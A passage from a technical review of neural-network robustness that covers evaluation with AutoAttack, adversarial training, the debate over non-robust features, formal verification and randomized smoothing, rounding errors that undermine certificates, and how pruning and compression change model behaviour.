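| Xiao, 2020 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |

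Testing the Pang network only with PGD and the usual loss would have made it look highly robust, but allowed changes could cause errors on every image. FAB had no effect on the Xiao network, while the attack without gradients was the most effective.

For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. For the other network, its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight, mainly because the original papers' attacks had been too weak. Some of those papers had also tested only part of the test set, but that could hardly explain such large gaps.

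AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists each network's best-known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

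A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the network's answer. Croce and Hein give an example where the two bounds are close. One network that reads handwritten digits still classified 93.96 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, and a certificate covered 93.32 per cent. The true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, so the 96.38 per cent reported in the original paper was too high.

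### Training against attacks, and its cost

The Madry network in the table came from the method that has held up best. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,c;\,\theta)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights. At each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for a change to each image that increases the loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst change is also a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The searches slow training. In PRBench, each pass through the training images took 30 seconds with PGD and 3 seconds without.

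*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these standings may omit the best current methods. For each dataset and limit, the table gives the most robust network and the average loss of ordinary accuracy among networks that Bunzel could compare with an ordinarily trained network of identical design.

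| Dataset and limit | Most robust network, no attack | Same network, after AutoAttack | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points (30 networks) |

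The best CIFAR-10 result is 75.28 per cent, far above the Madry network's 44.04, but changes that most people would not notice can still make the best network wrong on nearly a quarter of the images. No ordinary classifier exactly matches that network's design, but its accuracy without an attack is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

These averages are only rough estimates of how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources, whose training methods varied, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data, which would make the loss look smaller. PRBench trained both kinds of network itself and found that PGD training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points, while another variant of adversarial training lowered it by only 7.3.

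Robustness to one set of changes also does not guarantee robustness to another. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the evaluators counted only the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for both the attacks and the loss of accuracy. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

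$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A feature can be useful for classification without being robust to small input changes. A dog's ears are hard to erase with faint changes, but a subtle texture that is common in photographs of dogs may be easy to reverse. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the texture as readily as the ears, and an attacker can change its answer by reversing the texture. Adversarial training discourages the network from using the texture, but the network then loses whatever accuracy the texture provided.

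To test whether fragile features really predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else did:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, such as a dog, they chose another class, such as "cat".
3. They changed the image slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
4. They labelled the changed image "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
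5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the new network scored 63.3 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. If the changes had only exploited meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In another version, the researchers gave every image of a class the same new label, labelling all dogs as cats, for example. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, whereas a network that learned from visible shapes would have called real dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong.

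Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the small changes might contain faint traces of robust features, such as a cat's shape. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random labels. This weakens the random-label result, but such traces do not explain the fixed-label result, where the shapes in the image strongly indicate the wrong class.

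Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the experiment as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the effect also appears when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's weights. They think it copies the useful features.

Nakkiran showed that some attacks exploit no useful feature. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data, stay correct. These attacks succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images, but only 0.8 per cent also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these attacks, the new network scored 2.5 per cent on real photographs.

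Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed under changes of 0.01. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

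Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They claim that fragile features cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing quirks in networks will not remove all of it. The evidence supports this, although the size of the effect depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's own fixed-label test with ordinary PGD and a limit of 8/255, the new network gave the true class for 23.7 per cent of photographs and a wrong class based on the visible shapes for 40.4 per cent.

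Researchers also dispute whether the features are useful in any deeper sense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only one kind of feature, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with full images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This matters for what the features represent, but most image classifiers learn from labels, and the shortcuts do help those classifiers label images correctly.

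Later experiments suggest that the phenomenon extends beyond everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical data and finds fragile features that predict the label there too. *Natural Jammers* (2026), however, identifies unaltered test images on which such features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. A fragile feature may be a real property of the subject, unlike a spurious cue that holds in only one dataset, so high accuracy on held-out photographs is not evidence that a network avoids using fragile features.

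### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

If adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people can see, we might expect robust networks to agree with people about what an image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for image generator inputs that produced pictures the two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each chose between the two classes for 168 of them, so ten people judged each picture.

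Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so people were not guessing.

Because of how the researchers selected the pictures, the four networks' scores had to average 50 per cent, however closely the networks resembled people. The two networks compared on a picture always disagree, and the participant has to choose one of their two answers, so exactly one network is right each time. Every network also appeared in the same number of pictures. The informative finding is that none of the four stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation, that network scored 85.5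 to 87.9 per cent. The other three would have averaged about 38 per cent.

This constraint does not apply to pictures aimed at other networks, on which the four classifiers matched people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, scored 60.7 to 73.2 per cent. On average, these 17 agreed with an individual participant 67.3 per cent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. So robust networks share some of people's judgements, but they differ from people more than people differ from each other. The size of this gap applies only to these unusual pictures, on each of which two robust classifiers already disagreed, and it may be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

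Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more, though a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship. Adversarial training had constrained the four main classifiers' answers only within 4/255 of their training photographs, and the generated pictures did not have to be near any photograph. Robust accuracy also measures only how a network classifies images very close to the test images, not those further away.

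## Proving that no small change alters the answer

Attacks can only put an upper bound on robust accuracy. Ruling out every change in a stated set requires a proof, called a certificate. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, about small changes or other properties of the output. There are far too many inputs to try one at a time, so the verifier calculates limits on the output that hold for the whole set.

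For a classifier, the output to check is the lead, meaning the correct class's score minus a rival's. Let $c$ be the correct class, $j$ a rival and $X$ the set of inputs. The verifier looks for a number $\ell$ such that

$$\ell \;\le\; \min_{x\in X}\big[g_c(x)-g_j(x)\big]$$

If it finds a positive $\ell$ for every rival, no input in $X$ can change the answer.

### Interval propagation

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the lead is

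$$(x_1+x_2) - 4.5\,\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

Interval propagation works through the formula one operation at a time and records the lowest and highest value each result could have.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $4.5\,\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lead | −0.1 | 1.2 |

The lower limit of −0.1 comes from 0.8 − 0.9. Because it is negative, the method can't exclude a counterexample, although none exists. The true minimum is 0.1, at $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$. The limit is too low because the method treats the two parts of the formula as independent. The sum is 0.8 only when $x_1$ is 0.4, so it can't be 0.8 when the subtracted term is 0.9, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6.

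A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". It would still be sound, meaning it never reports a proof of a false claim, but it would be incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true claim.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can make progress by splitting the problem on the sign of $x_1-x_2$:

- If $x_1 \le x_2$, the maximum is 0 and the lead is $x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.8.
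- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the maximum is $x_1-x_2$ and the lead simplifies to $-3.5x_1+5.5x_2$. Its lowest value is $-3.5\times0.6+5.5\times0.4 = 0.1$.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the lead is always positive. Without the simplification, applying intervals to the original formula would give −0.1 again in the second case.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can also split the range of an input. Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.55 gives lower bounds of 0.125 and 0.05 on the two halves, using intervals alone.

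Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Many verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which lets them track how its output depends on the inputs. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, $\max(0,z)$ is at most $0.5z+0.1$. Substituting that line gives a lead of at least $-1.25x_1+3.25x_2-0.45$, whose minimum is 0.1, so this example needs no splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions can add up until splitting becomes necessary again.

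With enough time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. But each ReLU with an undecided sign can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every problem of that kind.

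### What verifiers can prove in practice

An annual competition tests verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million weights.

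| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys written rules |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the right class |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives changes of 1/255 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The obstacle appears at about the requested distance |
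| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | The label survives the change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple baseline found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so the advanced tools' advantage was mostly in proving claims.

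The 94 per cent figure applies to the benchmark instances, not to all the questions an engineer might ask. Almost a third of the instances concern the small sentence filters, and some of the claims are very narrow. One benchmark tests whether a robot's object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a harder test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images and ran out of time on 5 per cent of them. For one CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2/255, it certified 60.28 per cent of the images and ran out of time on 14.33 per cent, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent. At the usual limit of 8/255, the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of only 57.19 per cent. AutoAttack's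 upper bound on robust accuracy for the leading adversarially trained network is 75.28 per cent.

### Wrong proofs and borderline counterexamples

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. Even so, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

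These counts can miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They normally discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, sometimes reports that a property holds because sampling and optimisation found no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition recorded only two errors for it. Some benchmarks check the verifiers more directly by including hidden counterexamples or logic puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

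Rounding caused a different dispute. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for disproving it.

In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it using a fixed software version. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the specification, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for proving the claim. The outcome of a very close case can still depend on how a particular computer rounds.

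### Certificates from a limit on the slope

Some networks allow a much cheaper certificate. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the lead at $x$ is $m(x)$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

can bring the lead down to zero. In the example with two inputs, the steepest slope is $\sqrt{3.5^2+5.5^2}$, or about 6.52, and the lead at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), is 1. The certified radius is therefore about 0.153. The corners of the square are 0.141 from the centre, so this single division also proves the claim.

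The simplest way to bound $L$ for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result is often too large to be useful. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts this product between $10^{30}$ and $10^{130}$ for some common image classifiers. Engineers therefore design each layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large leads. A certificate then takes only one run of the network, as Brau and colleagues note. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with billions of weights and reports better results on ImageNet than earlier work of this kind.

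### Randomized smoothing

Another method works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure. Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ would most often choose if random noise were added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each input number. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer after any change with a Euclidean length below

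$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is

$$R = 0.25\times\big(2.326-(-2.326)\big) \approx 1.16$$

The proof for two classes uses the worst base classifier consistent with $p_A$, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the input a distance $r$ towards that boundary reduces the probability of the original class to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, the probability drops from 99 per cent to about 63 per cent at a distance of 1.0 and to 50 per cent at 1.16. No other classifier with the same $p_A$ can do worse, so the original class keeps its majority for any move shorter than 1.16.

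In practice nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class.
2. Run it on another 100,000 copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ with 99.9 per cent confidence, and use $1-p_A$ for $p_B$.
4. Give no certificate if the limit is 1/2 or less. Otherwise, report the class and the radius.

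If the class appears 99,000 times, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius in the example from 1.163 to about 1.145. The procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower limit of about 0.99993 for $p_A$, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$.

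Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures for each of several noise levels. The table shows the best result at each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A Euclidean radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change across its full range, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255, the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet, gives a Euclidean length of about 6.1, so none of these certificates covers every attack within that limit.

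The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not the base network $f$. If a company certifies $g$ but runs $f$ alone to save time, it has no guarantee for the system it is running. Using $g$ means running $f$ many times for each answer, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a check that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. They calibrate it so that, on average, it approves a changed answer for at most 5 per cent of future inputs. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, this cut the network runs per picture from 2,000 to 51. The guarantee is an average over many inputs, so an approval no longer proves anything about a particular picture.

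### When rounding breaks the proof

Most of these proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers usually round their results because they use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, for example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0.

Voráček and Hein showed how rounding can break randomized smoothing. When a computer adds noise to a number, the rounded results it can produce depend on the starting number. They wrote a one-line classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original input. It always does if the input was 210/255 plus noise, but only 46 per cent of the time if the input was 0 plus noise. The usual procedure certified that the smoothed answer stays the same within 1.26 of 210/255, but the answer is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

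Their repair rounds the noisy inputs to a fixed grid. The program draws the rounded result directly, using random integers and probabilities calculated to high precision, instead of adding noise to each value. The certified radius in the example fell to 0.6, which is consistent with the counterexample. For a real CIFAR-10 network, the certified accuracies barely changed, and the time per image rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for every image.

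Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates based on the slope. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose own code had a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then modified a digit classifier by adding very large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false at the usual radius. Murray's repair requires a larger lead, to allow for the largest change that rounding could make to the outputs. The repair reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where further measurements recovered most of the loss.

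Rounding is a small problem for an ordinary network but a serious one if somebody may have tampered with the weights. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. A proof about deployed software therefore has to cover how that software does its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known verdicts, which developers can use to test tools for such proofs.

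### What a certificate leaves unproved

A robustness certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right. If a network labels a scan of a tumour as healthy, a certificate may prove that it will give the same wrong answer for every similar scan. Certified accuracy counts only test images whose answers are both certified and correct, but checking correctness requires labels, which new images don't have. By contrast, the aircraft benchmark's specification is a set of written rules about whole ranges of flight conditions, so a proof there shows that the network obeys those rules.

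The allowed changes may also include some that should alter the answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. They could redraw many digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand, so for many of these images the certificate guaranteed a wrong answer.

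A set can also leave out changes that matter. Rotating a photograph slightly or taking it in different light may alter thousands of pixels by more than the limit, even though the right answer stays the same. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a picture by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that leaves the bird recognisable, so no radius could allow the noise and exclude the pineapple.

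A certificate covers only the inputs in its set, so certificates for 10,000 test images do not cover the next image. An engineer can compute a new certificate for each input as it arrives. If someone has already altered that input by less than the certified radius, the certificate shows that the original would have received the same answer. But an image from an unfamiliar scanner can also receive a certificate, even if the network gets most images from that scanner wrong.

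## Removing weights without losing accuracy

Pruning removes weights or larger parts from a network, whereas attacks and certificates deal with changes to its input. Engineers prune mainly to save memory, computation and energy, but the accuracy that remains is also evidence about the network. Many networks keep almost all their accuracy after losing most of their weights, though this alone doesn't show that the lost weights did nothing or that the remaining network is sound.

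### Pruning by weight size

The simplest method assumes that small weights matter least. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, describe the usual cycle:

1. Train the network.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value and set a fixed share of the smallest to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights, keeping the removed ones at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls too far.

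Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Engineers have used this cycle to reach 89 per cent sparsity in a 56-layer CIFAR-10 classifier while keeping its accuracy. They can also remove whole filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one pattern. This speeds up the network more on ordinary hardware than removing individual weights does, but accuracy usually starts to drop at a lower sparsity.

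Bollig's untidy network, which approximates the larger of two numbers, shows why retraining matters. Apart from the constant 0.07 it has nine weights, and the four smallest are −0.1, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.33. Setting those four to zero eliminates $h_1$ and leaves

$$0.07 + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$$

For inputs between 0 and 10, removing four of the network's nine weights reduces the share of outputs within 0.1 of the right answer, which is the larger input, from 96 per cent to about 33 per cent. Raising one of the remaining weights from 0.84 to 0.885 brings every output for these inputs within 0.08 of the right answer, so the five-weight network is more accurate than the original.

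The four removed weights had contributed to the network's accuracy, since without them it was wrong on two thirds of inputs. After the adjustment, another weight compensated for them. When a pruned network keeps its score, the engineer can conclude that the removed weights were not needed for that score on that test, given any retraining that followed.

Preserving accuracy after removing weights doesn't show that the remaining computation is right. If a large network had learned to tell stars from moons by which corner of the picture they were in, an engineer could probably remove most of its weights and still see a perfect score, because the corner rule is so simple. Pruning also doesn't make a network understandable. With 95 per cent of its weights removed, the VGG-16 image classifier would still have almost seven million.

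### The lottery ticket result

If a small network can do the task, engineers might save effort by training it from the start. Earlier attempts at this had usually been less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that accuracy depended on the starting weights. They trained a network from random weights, then pruned the smallest weights, as usual. Next, they reset each surviving weight to its value before training and trained the smaller network from there. They repeated this many times, removing about 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each round.

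Frankle and Carbin's first network read handwritten digits and had 266,000 weights. With 79 per cent of the weights removed, it reached its lowest validation error 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 86.5 per cent removed, its test accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it fell back to the full network's level only when 96.4 per cent were removed. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall with about 79 per cent removed.

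"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that a large, randomly initialized network generally contains a smaller network that, trained alone, can match the whole network's accuracy in no more training steps. The paper calls these smaller networks "winning tickets". Three small networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed above their original accuracy until about 98 per cent of their weights had been removed. Deeper networks were harder to prune this way, and at higher learning rates the method worked only if the rate started low and then increased.

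Frankle and Carbin had to train the full network to find each ticket, so the extra weights may have been useful during training even if the final network could do without them. This history therefore doesn't prove that most weights are useless, although it is sometimes presented as proof. Liu, Zhang and colleagues still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024).

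### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a network and its pruned copy each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. They could make the same ten mistakes and agree on everything. They could also make ten different mistakes each:

| | Pruned copy right | Pruned copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 80 | 10 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 0 |

They now disagree on 20 questions. In general, if the error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and both networks are wrong on a share $b$ of the items, they disagree on

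$$e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

of a yes-or-no test. With two error rates of 10 per cent, this can be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and accuracy alone does not reveal where in that range it falls.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips" in compressed language models, meaning answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of their models had weights rounded to fewer digits, which also saves memory. Across seven tests, rounding changed average accuracy by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. When they pruned a Llama 2 model by removing its final layers, flips on the MMLU test rose almost linearly with the amount removed, even where accuracy had not dropped.

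The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In one 70-billion-weight model, rounding changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If such a model started at 60 per cent accuracy, it would lose 3.0 points from right answers that changed. Wrong answers that changed would make up 5.3 per cent of all answers, and probably at least a third of those would become right. If exactly a third did, the model would gain about 1.8 points, so accuracy would drop by about 1.2 points while nearly 5 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong.

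Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that results in use may be worse. Flips may not matter to people who need only the average score, but they matter a great deal to a company that has built other software around the original network's answers or has already checked those answers by hand.

A more recent study counted changes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gave original and altered models the same preceding text and recorded how often the most probable token changed. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 models, including copies with pruned weights, missing layers and rounded numbers. The share of changed tokens closely followed the total variation between the two sets of probabilities, averaged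 over positions:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the original's and the copy's probabilities for token $v$. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.04 typically meant that about 4 per cent of the top choices had changed. The rule was less accurate on computer code for two of the models. Felicio also cautions that closeness to the original is not the same as accuracy on a task, because a copy can differ from the original and still be right.

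### Noisy and unfamiliar images

A pruned network may match the original on ordinary test images but do worse on altered ones. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below the unpruned network's. They did this with ordinary test images and with images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and the like. They tested both networks on the same images, so the comparison doesn't count accuracy that the unpruned network also loses on altered images.

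| Network | Training data | Removable weights, ordinary images | Removable weights, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG-16 and WRN16-8 seemed to tolerate the removal of weights equally well on ordinary images, but only WRN16-8 still tolerated it on altered images. The results for altered images are averages over many kinds of alteration. For some kinds of noise, ResNet-20 could lose almost no weights without becoming less accurate than the original network, although people could still recognise the images easily.

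Training and retraining on altered images recovered much of the lost tolerance. However, the alterations that Liebenwein and colleagues held back for testing came from the same four families as those used in training, so the result may not extend to unexpected kinds of change. They advise pruning fully only if training can account for every shift the network will encounter, and not pruning at all if unexpected shifts are likely. The advice not to prune at all is stricter than the evidence requires, since pruning did little harm to WRN16-8, but nobody could have identified WRN16-8 as the safer network from its ordinary test score.

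### Harm concentrated in some groups

Pruning also tends to change some answers much more than others. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares groups of pruned and unpruned networks and identifies the images on which the two groups' most common answers differ. At 90 per cent sparsity, these made up 10.27 per cent of the ImageNet test images and 2.16 per cent of CIFAR-10's. They were difficult for the unpruned networks too. People who examined a sample of the ImageNet ones found that 59 per cent showed several objects, so some of the disagreement concerned pictures with more than one reasonable label.

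Removing weights can also affect some groups of people more than others. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether the celebrities in CelebA, a large set of face photographs, had blond hair. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent. The paper reports that false positives, where the network wrongly answers "blond", rose by 49.54 per cent for men and 6.32 per cent for everyone else. These increases are relative to the original rates, so the table gives the actual error rates for both false positives and missed blonds.

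| Group | False positives, before → after | Missed blonds, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.9% |
| Labelled not male | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.09% → 26.8% |

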